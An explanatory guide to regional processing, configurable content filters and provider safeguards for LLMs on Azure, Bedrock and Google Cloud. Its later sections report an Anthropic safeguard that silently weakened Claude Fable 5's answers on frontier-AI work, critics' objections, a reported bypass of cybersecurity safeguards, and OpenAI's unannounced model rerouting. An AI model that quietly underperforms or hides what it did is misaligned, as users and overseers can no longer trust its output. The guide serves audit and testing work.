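Regional endpoints need the most care because a request may be processed outside the region it was sent to. A request to `us-central1`, in Iowa, stays within the United States but may leave Iowa. For European regions, Google Cloud commits to processing requests to some models in a particular country, such as France or Germany, but for other models it commits only to processing within the EU. In June 2025 Google Cloud stated that if processing was unavailable in the region a customer called, it would use another available region. By May 2026 it warned instead that regional endpoints missing from its tables, including those in the Middle East, carried no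 guarantee about where requests are processed.

A model can also be available at an endpoint without any promise about where it runs. Hamamoto (2026), in *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region*, compared two of Google's tables on 6 September. One listed seven Google models that customers could call at the Tokyo endpoint, and the other listed eight entries for which Google committed to processing requests in Japan. The lists only partly overlapped. For example, customers could call `gemini-embedding-001`, which turns text into numbers for search, at the Tokyo endpoint, but Google did not commit to processing those requests in Japan. A company could therefore confirm that its chatbot met a residency rule but overlook the search system that reads the same documents.

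For two models, the commitment to process requests in a particular place depended on how much text the customer used. Google committed to processing Gemini 2.5 Flash requests in Japan with the configuration for up to 128,000 tokens, but not with the one for a million. An application that started sending whole sets of documents might therefore lose the commitment without changing its endpoint or model ID.

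### Claude on Microsoft Foundry

When Claude became generally available on Microsoft Foundry in mid-2026, European customers could send requests to an endpoint in Sweden, but the model could run anywhere. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ said the Swedish deployments were Global Standard. Microsoft offered global processing or a US data zone. In July 2026 it had no EU data zone for Claude, although it had one for Azure's OpenAI models. Another practitioner said that for this reason a large Dutch bank did not allow Claude through Foundry.

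The service's hosting also changed that year. In April, Sondre (2026), a customer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, wrote that Claude on Foundry ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, and quoted an Anthropic document that excluded Foundry from the company's statements about data residency. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* later described the models as hosted on Azure, though Anthropic still operated the inference. A vendor assessment from April would therefore have been wrong about the hosting by late summer.

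Anthropic's statements about Europe could also mislead a buyer. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* listed Foundry among the services where European customers could choose country-specific deployment. But according to InfoQ, Anthropic's regional compliance page marked Foundry in Europe as "Coming 2026".

In November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that European organisations would get access to Claude within that boundary. The announcement covers Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, but not applications that call Claude through Foundry. Owners of those applications need to check which data zones Foundry offers for the Claude model they use.

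### Models, features and answers

Restricting where requests are processed often means using an older model. For Azure's Japan East region on 6 September 2026, Hamamoto counted 37 OpenAI model entries with global processing, five with data-zone processing and five for regional deployments billed per token. Of the five regional entries, only GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o generated text, and the other three were embedding models for search. Customers who reserved capacity had 15 regional options, including GPT-5.4 but no GPT-5.6 models.

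New models tend to launch first in deployments that can process requests across a wide area. Microsoft launched GPT-5.6 in global and data zone deployments. On Google Cloud, Hamamoto found that none of the seven Asia-Pacific regional endpoints offered Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Flash model at the time. Hosts sometimes add local processing later for a few models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Bedrock could process Claude requests within India, but it named only Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock*.

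Safety features and tools also vary by region. Microsoft offers its separate Content Safety service only in certain regions, and the tools available to its AI agents differ by region too. Its Azure Government regions have content filters but lack fine-tuning and batch jobs, among other features. Bedrock guardrails can also run across regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference* (2025), so the filter may run in a different region from the model. Microsoft attributes regional differences in its speech features to the hardware in each region, but it does not identify the processors that run each model in its list of deployment types.

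These documented differences concern data handling or what a customer can select. There is much less evidence about whether the same model version gives different answers in different regions. In December 2025 Microsoft stated that all deployment types could perform "the exact same inference operations", with differences in billing, scale and performance. That is a claim about functions rather than a measurement of answers, and Microsoft's June 2026 text does not repeat it. AWS and Google Cloud do not compare answers in their descriptions of regional options either.

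The same model version could in principle behave differently in different regions, because the serving stack may vary between them and a router can send a request to the wrong kind of server. A customer could look for such differences by running a behavioural test on regional deployments of one version in two places. A global deployment is harder to test because its answers may come from many regions. Checking the version first is also essential, because someone who compared a regional deployment in Japan East with a global one could easily be comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6.

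### A one-word change

Suppose the clinic has a second application that summarises patients' letters. It calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Bedrock from Frankfurt through the profile `eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6`. An engineer reads in AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* that global profiles cost about 10% less than geographic ones, and changes `eu` to `global`.

| | `eu.` prefix | `global.` prefix |
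|---|---|---|
| Region the application calls | Frankfurt | Frankfurt |
| Model version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Region of the log entries | Frankfurt | Frankfurt |
| Price per token | Geographic rate | About 10% lower |
| Where the model may run | A fixed list of regions in AWS's EU geography | Supported commercial AWS regions worldwide |
| Can the list grow under this ID? | No | Yes |

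The application keeps running if its permissions allow the global profile. Permissions that name only the `eu.` profile would stop it. A rule that forbids particular regions by name might not stop it, because AWS records the region of a global request as "unspecified" in one of its permission checks. The summaries still come from the same model version, so a behavioural test would probably not detect the change. Comparing configuration snapshots would reveal the new prefix if the snapshots record the whole ID.

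For now, the change affects only where AWS processes the letters, because Sonnet 4.6 does not require AWS to retain them. Six months later, the clinic might switch to Claude Fable 5.2, keep the `global.` prefix and set `aws_review` because the model requires it. AWS would then keep every letter and summary for up to 30 days in whichever region processed it. A reviewer who looked only at the model change could miss this, because the prefix would already be part of the baseline.

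The other two hosts have similar settings. On Azure, the clinic would use a deployment with the code `GlobalStandard` instead of `DataZoneStandard`, although Microsoft would still keep stored data in the clinic's geography. On Google Cloud, customers set the location variable to "GLOBAL" to use Claude worldwide, according to Google's instructions.

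## How do the safety filters a customer configures come to differ?

Two deployments of the same model can have different guardrails because the guardrail is a separate setting, and each cloud attaches it in a different place. Azure attaches it to a deployment or an agent. On Amazon Bedrock, the application normally names a guardrail when it calls the model, and Google's filters are parameters of the request. If a team leaves the setting out, Azure applies Microsoft's default guardrail, Bedrock applies none unless an administrator has enforced one, and recent Gemini models run with the adjustable filters off.

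### Azure's default guardrail

An Azure guardrail is a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it, and an action, either blocking the content or only noting it in the response. New model deployments get a guardrail called `Microsoft.DefaultV2`. For text models, Microsoft lists the following defaults.

| Risk | What the filter scans | Severity threshold |
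|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Prompts and answers | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts | None (detected or not) |
| Copied text, such as song lyrics, and copied public code | Answers | None (detected or not) |

The list does not include indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in a document for the model to read. Customers have to add a control for these themselves, and their application has to mark where each document begins and ends. Microsoft also warns that the quality of the four severity filters may vary outside the languages it trained and tested them on, which are English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese.

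Customers can easily set the severity thresholds backwards. A threshold of Low blocks content of low, medium and high severity, while High blocks only the most severe. Microsoft's older *Content filtering* page describes blocking all three levels as the strictest configuration. But Microsoft's newer overview labels Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive", beside descriptions that show the opposite. Microsoft's configuration guide also advises customers to start restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds", which would lead an engineer who took it literally to choose the loosest filter.

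Customers can loosen the four severity filters to High on their own, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. They have a reason to want fewer checks, since Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds 50 to 100 milliseconds of latency at each point where it scans.

Microsoft's default guardrail covers only models that Azure sells directly, except for OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. It doesn't cover Claude, a partner product that Microsoft classes as non-Microsoft. In May 2026, when Claude on Foundry was still in preview, Microsoft told customers to set up content safety themselves because Foundry had no built-in filtering for Claude deployments. A team that replaced a GPT model with Claude in the same Foundry project could therefore lose the whole guardrail.

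Even within a single deployment, some requests can be filtered and others not. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* covers serverless deployments in the older Foundry portal, where the default filter applies only to requests made through the Model Inference API. Requests to the same deployment through another API are not filtered unless the customer builds filtering separately. Customers can also turn the filter off for one endpoint with a toggle on its details page.

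### Custom guardrails and agents on Azure

A customer assigns a custom guardrail to a deployment by selecting the guardrail in the portal or setting the deployment's `raiPolicyName` property to the guardrail's name. The change takes effect immediately. If someone later removes the deployment from the guardrail's list, Azure returns the deployment to the Microsoft default, and the application keeps working with different thresholds. Editing a custom guardrail's controls without renaming it also changes the protection of every deployment assigned to it, while `raiPolicyName` stays the same.

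A request can override the deployment's guardrail by naming another one in the `x-policy-id` header. This doesn't work if the request contains an image, in which case the default guardrail applies. A clinic that relied on the header would have one filter for text-only questions and another for questions with a photo of a rash.

The structure of a request can also affect what gets filtered. In the Chat Completions API, Azure checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a programmer moves a patient's text from the user message into the standing instructions, those checks may no longer cover it, even though the guardrail's settings haven't changed.

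An agent is an application in which the model can call tools, such as a program that searches records or sends email. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model deployment. A guardrail assigned to the agent completely replaces the deployment's, so later improvements to the deployment's guardrail don't reach the agent.

In an example from Microsoft, a model deployment scans for violence at the High setting, and an agent that uses the model scans at the Low setting. The agent's guardrail has no violence control for tools.

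| Point | Deployment's guardrail | Agent's guardrail (the one in force) |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | High | Low |
| Call to a tool | Not available for models | No scan for violence |
| Tool's response | Not available for models | No scan for violence |
| Final answer | High | Low |

Low is the stricter threshold, so people who chat with the agent get more filtering than they would from the model alone. But the agent could email a violent threat through a tool, and no violence filter would check the text. A tester who used only the chat window would conclude that the agent was better protected than the model.

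Companies can use guardrail policies to set minimum controls across a subscription or resource group. According to Microsoft, a deployment that doesn't meet these minimums appears under "Violations detected", and someone then fixes its settings. Results appear only after a scan, and administrators can exempt particular deployments. Microsoft describes these policies as rules for model deployments, and an agent's guardrail replaces the deployment's, so a reviewer should check agents separately even when every deployment complies.

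### Drafts, versions and tiers on Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock keeps an editable working draft of each guardrail, from which customers can create numbered versions. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the draft's settings when the version is created, so later edits to the draft don't change it. An application that calls version 3 keeps the same settings until someone points it to another version, while one that calls the draft picks up each edit.

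A script that checks the settings can easily read the wrong copy. A `GetGuardrail` request that gives no version number returns the draft, according to AWS's *View information about guardrail versions*. A request to list guardrails also returns only drafts unless it names a particular guardrail. If the clinic approved version 3 but its application still calls version 2, a script that reads the draft may find the approved settings and report no drift. If a colleague is trying out a looser draft, the same script will report drift even though the application hasn't changed.

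Guardrail versions have no Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the identifier that AWS uses for resources, and an access policy for a guardrail applies to all of its versions. An application with permission to use the approved version may therefore also be able to use an older, looser one.

Since June 2025 customers have also had to choose a tier for some of a guardrail's checks. The table is based on AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* as of November 2026, except for the number of languages, which comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

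| | Classic | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French, Spanish | Up to 60 at launch |
| Cross-region processing | Not supported | Customer must opt in |
| Maximum length of a denied topic's definition | 200 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Detection of prompt leakage (attempts to extract hidden instructions) | No | Yes |
| Harmful content in code comments and names | No specific support | Yes |

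Two guardrails with the same filter strengths can protect German-speaking patients differently if one uses Classic and the other Standard. Standard requires cross-region processing, so a data protection officer who insists on one region is choosing Classic, perhaps without realising it covers only three languages.

Moving from Classic to Standard can also change which answers get through. Contextual grounding, which checks whether an answer follows from its source text, is strict in Classic but allows more reasoning and conversation in Standard. AWS suggests that teams stay on Classic if they have tuned their grounding thresholds there and haven't retested them on Standard. Regional availability also differs by check. London supports the tiers in general but isn't among the 11 regions with Standard grounding checks, so requesting them there returns an error.

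### Central enforcement on Bedrock

Since April 2026, administrators have been able to enforce a guardrail across a whole organisation or a single account, rather than relying on each application to name one (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The administrator chooses a numbered version, and Bedrock applies it to model calls automatically. Member accounts cannot modify it.

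When an application names its own guardrail in addition to the central one, Bedrock applies both. If the two contain the same control, Bedrock uses the more restrictive setting, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*. An application team can therefore add to the central guardrail but cannot weaken it. This is safer than Azure's treatment of agents, where a new guardrail can remove protection that the model's guardrail provided.

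Central enforcement still has gaps, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* makes it possible to identify:

- An account-level rule covers calls from one account in one region. If a team starts calling Bedrock from a second region, the administrator has to create the rule there too.
- Administrators can include or exclude particular models. With an include list, an application that switches to a model not on the list loses the enforced guardrail.
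- A "Selective" setting scans only the content that callers have tagged. AWS recommends the "Comprehensive" setting for administrators who don't want to depend on callers.
- A wrong ARN in an organisation's policy can leave the safeguards unenforced, and can also stop accounts from using Bedrock's models.

Automated Reasoning checks, which test factual claims in an answer, don't work with central enforcement. An organisation that needs them still has to rely on each application to turn them on.

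### Google's defaults changed with the model generations

Google now leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off by default. Its Gemini API documentation shows how this default changed. The first two rows of the table come from older Google texts, and the last comes from Google's *Safety settings*.

| Date of the text | Default when the customer sets no threshold |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | "Block some": medium or high probability of harm, in all categories |
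| November 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for others, with exceptions for one category, civic integrity |
| October 2026 | "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later |

A team that never set a threshold could therefore lose its filters just by upgrading from an early Gemini model to a recent one. On Google Cloud, too, the default is `OFF` from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The same page's instructions for direct web requests still list `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default, so someone who read only those instructions would wrongly expect the newer models to filter by default.

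Google justifies the new default by "the model's inherent safety" and recommends changing it only if an application consistently needs a different setting. Elsewhere, Google describes Gemini's default protection as suited to workflows "where no malicious input is expected" and warns that determined attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks. The default may be reasonable for an internal tool, but a public website has to expect malicious input. Customers can't turn off Google's fixed protections, such as those against child abuse material.

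Customers set Google's safety thresholds in each request, so two parts of one program can use different filters. The same threshold can also work differently on the Gemini API and Google Cloud's API. The Gemini API filters content based only on the probability that it is harmful. By default, Google Cloud's API also uses a score for how severe the harm would be, and either score can trigger a block. With `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, Google Cloud's API would block an answer with a low probability but high severity, while the Gemini API would allow it. Google Cloud's web console uses probability alone, so a threshold tested there may block more content when a programmer copies it into code.

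Google promises not to update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, though it may change the filter for future versions. Keeping the model version fixed therefore keeps this filter fixed too. When Google redirects a model name to a newer model, as it did with two Flash models in October 2026, the filter may change along with the weights.

The three clouds use similar words for opposite settings, which can catch out a team that copies its configuration from one to another.

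| Service | Setting | Strictest value | Loosest value that still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Severity threshold | Low | High |
| Bedrock | Filter strength | `HIGH` | `LOW` |
| Gemini API | Block threshold | `block_low_and_above` | `block_only_high` |

### Moving the clinic's assistant

The clinic's assistant needs more capacity than its Azure deployment, "patient-help", can provide. An engineer creates "patient-help-2" in another region with the same model version and changes the deployment name in the application.

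The old deployment had a custom guardrail called `clinic-strict`. The clinic had set its self-harm threshold to Low for answers, because Microsoft's low-severity category includes instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. It kept the threshold at Medium for patients' questions, because the low-severity category also includes messages from people who describe their own experiences and ask for help. The guardrail also blocked indirect attacks, because patients can upload letters.

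According to Microsoft, customers create filters within an Azure resource and then associate them with deployments. The new deployment is in a new resource, where nobody has created `clinic-strict`, so Azure assigns the default filter.

| Setting | `patient-help` | `patient-help-2` |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A | A |
| `raiPolicyName` | `clinic-strict` | `Microsoft.DefaultV2` |
| Self-harm in questions | Medium | Medium |
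| Self-harm in answers | **Low** | **Medium** |
| Hate, sexual content, violence | Medium | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | Block | Block |
| Indirect attacks in documents | **Block** | **No scan** |

Most responses from the two deployments would look the same. Microsoft suggests checking that the safety policies are active by sending a prompt that exceeds a threshold. But a request for methods of self-harm would fail with an HTTP 400 error on both deployments, so this test can confirm that a guardrail is active but can't identify which one. To tell them apart, the clinic needs test cases that the old guardrail blocks and the default allows.

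| Test | Old deployment | New deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Question about opening hours | Answer | Answer |
| Request for self-harm methods | HTTP 400 error | HTTP 400 error |
| Question that draws out advice on an extreme diet | No answer; `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | Answer; `self_harm` shows severity `low` and `filtered: false` |
| Letter with hidden instructions | Blocked | Processed, with no result for indirect attacks |

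The third test works only if the model gives the advice. If the model declines by itself, its answer may count as safe and pass both filters, so the clinic should first try several questions on the old deployment and keep the ones that its filter blocked. Microsoft returns the detailed results in the stable API version 2024-02-01 and in preview versions from 2023-06-01-preview onwards, so a client using an older version could miss them.

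The engineer could have made the mistake obvious by naming `clinic-strict` in the `x-policy-id` header of each text request. The new resource has no guardrail of that name, so Azure would have returned an `InvalidContentFilterPolicy` error instead of using the default without warning.

A correctly assigned guardrail can also fail to run. If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still succeeds and the customer gets an unfiltered answer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then contains the code `content_filter_error` inside `content_filter_results`. The clinic's application should look for that code before it shows the answer to a patient.

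On Bedrock, the response should include an assessment from the enforced guardrail, so a missing assessment is a reason to check the rule. On Google Cloud, a filtered answer has the finish reason `SAFETY` and safety ratings, but with the filters `OFF` the response has no ratings. Claude on Foundry returns responses in Claude's standard format, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. If the clinic had moved there instead, code that searched for Azure's filter results would need to treat their absence as a warning rather than a pass.

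## What happens when the provider's own safeguards intervene?

When a provider classifier flags a request, the service may refuse it, hand it to another model, delay the answer or suspend the customer's access. In November 2026, Anthropic's own API refused flagged requests by default, and customers had to opt in to have another model answer instead. The response shows both outcomes, so an application can detect them if it reads the right fields. For a few days in June 2026, however, Anthropic used a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 that weakened some answers without any sign of this in the response.

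Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports scores of 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a classifier intervened and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own. Fable 5's published score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

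Fallback was much rarer in general use. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. The rate depends heavily on the type of work, so customers need to measure their own.

### A refusal that looks like a success

When a classifier stops a request to a Claude model, the API returns HTTP 200, the code for success. The response has a `stop_reason` of `refusal`, and its content is empty if the model had not yet written anything. Monitoring that counts HTTP errors will miss these refusals. In a batch job, the refused item comes back as "succeeded".

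A `stop_details` object gives the reason. Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026 lists five categories.

| Category | What the request might do | Charge if refused before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware or attacks on software | No |
| `bio` | Help cause biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Get the model to print its internal reasoning | Yes |
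| `general_harms` | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

The category can also be null, so an application should check `stop_reason` rather than look for a category it knows.

In June, Anthropic did not charge for any of these early refusals. It now charges for them in three categories to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale. It chose categories where it finds few false positives. A customer's bill for refused requests could therefore rise without any change to the application.

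Classifiers also stop harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the service switched to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. A clinic would have reason to worry about a filter that sensitive to biology.

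An application's own instructions can also trigger a refusal. Some developers tell a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, which can be refused under `reasoning_extraction`. The wording may be in the system prompt or in a tool description, where a programmer might overlook it. The developer has to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category.

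A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text, but an application that displays words as they arrive may already have shown a patient incomplete advice.

Refusals can also distort safety and capability tests. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats a refusal as an ordinary output by default, and the task typically scores zero, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. That result is indistinguishable from a genuine failure. The `fail_on_refusal` option turns the refusal into an error instead.

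### Handing the request to another model

With server-side fallback, a customer adds a `fallbacks` parameter and the API retries a declined request on another model within the same call. The customer can name up to three models, which the API tries in order, or set the parameter to `"default"`, which lets Anthropic choose a model for each category of refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish its choices for each model and may change them, so an organisation that has tested a particular fallback model should name it.

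The fallback runs only when a classifier declines the request. If the requested model is overloaded, the customer gets an error as usual. If the model itself writes a refusal, the customer receives that refusal as the response.

In Anthropic's sample response, the application requested Fable 5, a classifier declined the request, and Opus 4.8 answered. Three parts of the response show this.

| Part of the response | Sample value | What it records |
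|---|---|---|
| `model` | `claude-opus-4-8` | The model that produced the returned answer |
| `fallback` block in `content` | From `claude-fable-5` to `claude-opus-4-8`, category `cyber` | The point of the switch and the reason for it |
| `usage.iterations`, first entry | `message`, `claude-fable-5`, 535 tokens in, none out | The declined attempt |
| `usage.iterations`, second entry | `fallback_message`, `claude-opus-4-8`, 412 tokens in, 264 out | The attempt that answered |

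The top-level token counts cover only the attempt that produced the answer, so a cost report based on them leaves out the declined attempt. In the block, the "from" name repeats the string the customer sent, while the "to" name is always the full ID. A `fallback_message` entry also appears when the last model on the list declines, so the application needs to check `stop_reason` too to confirm that the second model answered.

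Streaming, in which the service sends the answer piece by piece, makes it harder to tell from the record which model answered. If the decline comes before any output, the first event identifies the fallback model. If it comes later, the first event has already identified the requested model, so a log that keeps only that event will record the wrong model. The fallback model then continues from the text already sent, and the patient reads one answer written by two models. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model answers without seeing it.

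If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API skips it, returns the refusal and suggests a model to try directly. The fallback setting applies only to the request that contains it, so an agent that makes further model calls through its tools needs the setting on each of those calls, as does any code that resends a failed request. Anthropic advises customers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between them.

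### Sticky routing

After a conversation falls back, later turns can go straight to the fallback model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying for an attempt on the requested model that a classifier would probably decline again. To keep track of the choice, the API stores for about an hour a hash (a short code calculated from the conversation so far) and the name of the model that answered.

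No model declines these later turns, so their responses contain no new `fallback` block. Suppose the clinic's staff use an assistant built on Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the named fallback.

| Turn | Request | Model that answers | New `fallback` block? | `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the hygiene policy | Fable 5 | No | No `fallback_message` |
| 2 | How does this virus enter cells? (flagged) | Opus 4.8 | Yes | `message` for Fable 5, then `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 |
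| 3, a few minutes later | Draft a staff rota | Opus 4.8 | No | Only `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 |
| 4, the next morning | Shorten the rota | Fable 5, unless a classifier declines again | Only after a decline | Depends on the outcome |

A monitoring script that counted `fallback` blocks would find only one of the first day's two fallback answers. It should instead count `fallback_message` entries and compare the `model` field with the requested model.

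Sticky routing could also spoil a safety test. If a tester asks 50 questions in one conversation and a classifier declines the fifth, the remaining 45 answers may come from the fallback model. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this. Repeating the long conversation may produce a different sequence of models, because Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and the requested model may run again at any time.

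In June, sticky routing applied only to non-streaming requests. By November, it also covered streaming requests. So an application that always streams and includes `fallbacks` would have begun staying on the fallback model at some point between those months, even if its code hadn't changed.

### Which platforms retry, and which leave it to the customer

When a classifier declines a request, the result depends on how the customer reaches the model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's web, desktop and phone apps automatically switched to the latest Opus model and told the user, while the API returned a refusal by default. A doctor who tried such a question in the app would have got an answer from Opus, but a clinic's application sending the same question through the API would have got a refusal.

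The platforms with server-side fallback also changed between Anthropic's documentation of 16 June and that of 24 November.

| Platform | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Server-side fallback, in beta | Server-side fallback, in beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS (separate from Bedrock) | Server-side fallback, in beta | No longer listed |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Not listed | Server-side fallback, in beta |
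| Google Cloud's own service (Vertex AI) | Customer's software retries | Customer's software retries |
| Amazon Bedrock | Customer's software retries | Customer's software retries |
| Microsoft Foundry | Customer's software retries | Customer's software retries |
| Batch jobs | Customer resubmits | Customer resubmits |

Google Cloud customers can thus buy the same Claude model in two forms, only one of which retries a refused request by itself.

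Elsewhere the customer can use middleware, an add-on in Anthropic's programming libraries that detects a refusal and resends the request. It marks each switch with the same `fallback` block and keeps later turns on the model that accepted the request, if the application reuses the same state object. In June the middleware was available for five programming languages, and customers using Ruby or PHP had to write the retry themselves.

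Bedrock customers have particular reason to set up a retry on a second model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of previous Claude models and tells customers to treat a refusal as a "primary response path". A refusal on Bedrock may include a credit token that reduces the cost of sending the conversation to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. A team that moved from the Claude API to Bedrock without writing the retry would see more unanswered questions from the same model.

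Evaluations can go wrong in the same way. UK AISI's Inspect tool ignores its fallback setting on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure, and shows a warning. Someone who ran the same test on the Claude API and on Bedrock could mistake the missing fallback for a difference in the model.

Anthropic extended the classifiers to more models during these months. Its June guide to refusals covered only Fable 5, whereas the November list also included Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback on any platform. Upgrading a small, cheap model can therefore introduce a kind of refusal that an application's developers never planned for.

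### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. The card described a safeguard for requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier LLMs, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

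The passage in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists three methods. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and expected "minimal behavioral impact" in other respects.

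The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry were never hidden in this way. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these safeguards, or the one against distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), switched them to Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) correctly reported this difference in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

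The original text ruled out a switch to another model, but some accounts of the hidden safeguard described one. Futurism said it was "quietly bumping" people down to less powerful models, and Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly described requests being invisibly sent to a less capable model. Because there was no switch, the `model` field in the logs would still have shown Fable 5, with no `fallback` block and no second entry in the usage record. A behavioural test would have detected the safeguard only if its prompts included this kind of work and the tester had an unweakened version for comparison.

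Anthropic introduced the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build similarly dangerous systems without similar precautions. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also work against people willing to break the terms. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the restriction. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which it said let it release the model sooner with few false positives.

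Critics objected most to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for cybersecurity, and saw the policy as a way to protect the company's lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, similarly pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while it held others back. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

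Anthropic's argument about probing has some force, since an attacker who sees each refusal can adjust the next attempt. But it doesn't address the objection that customers paying for Fable 5 couldn't tell a weakened answer from a poor one. Nobody outside the company could check the 0.03% estimate either. The method also carried a technical risk. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, though it found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

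Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told WIRED, and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8 in the apps, and the API would refuse them and give the category `frontier_llm` as the reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category.

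The change did not fix answers customers had already received. An organisation that tested Fable 5 on machine-learning work in the model's first days cannot tell from its saved responses whether the hidden safeguard affected them.

Anthropic soon changed Fable 5's safeguards again. After a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to it, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended it for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. A customer who had measured refusals in June would have needed to measure them again, even though the model was still called Fable 5.

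### How OpenAI and Google handle flagged requests

OpenAI rerouted flagged requests in Codex, its programming tool, before it had set up user notices. On 12 February 2026, a user noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging, found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's `model` field, and posted the result in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

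The log is one person's report, but it matches OpenAI's description. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent high-risk cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. Harmless work could trigger this, and users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's plan to add notices throughout Codex. OpenAI therefore revealed the switch in the logs from the start, but most people who use a programming tool don't read them.

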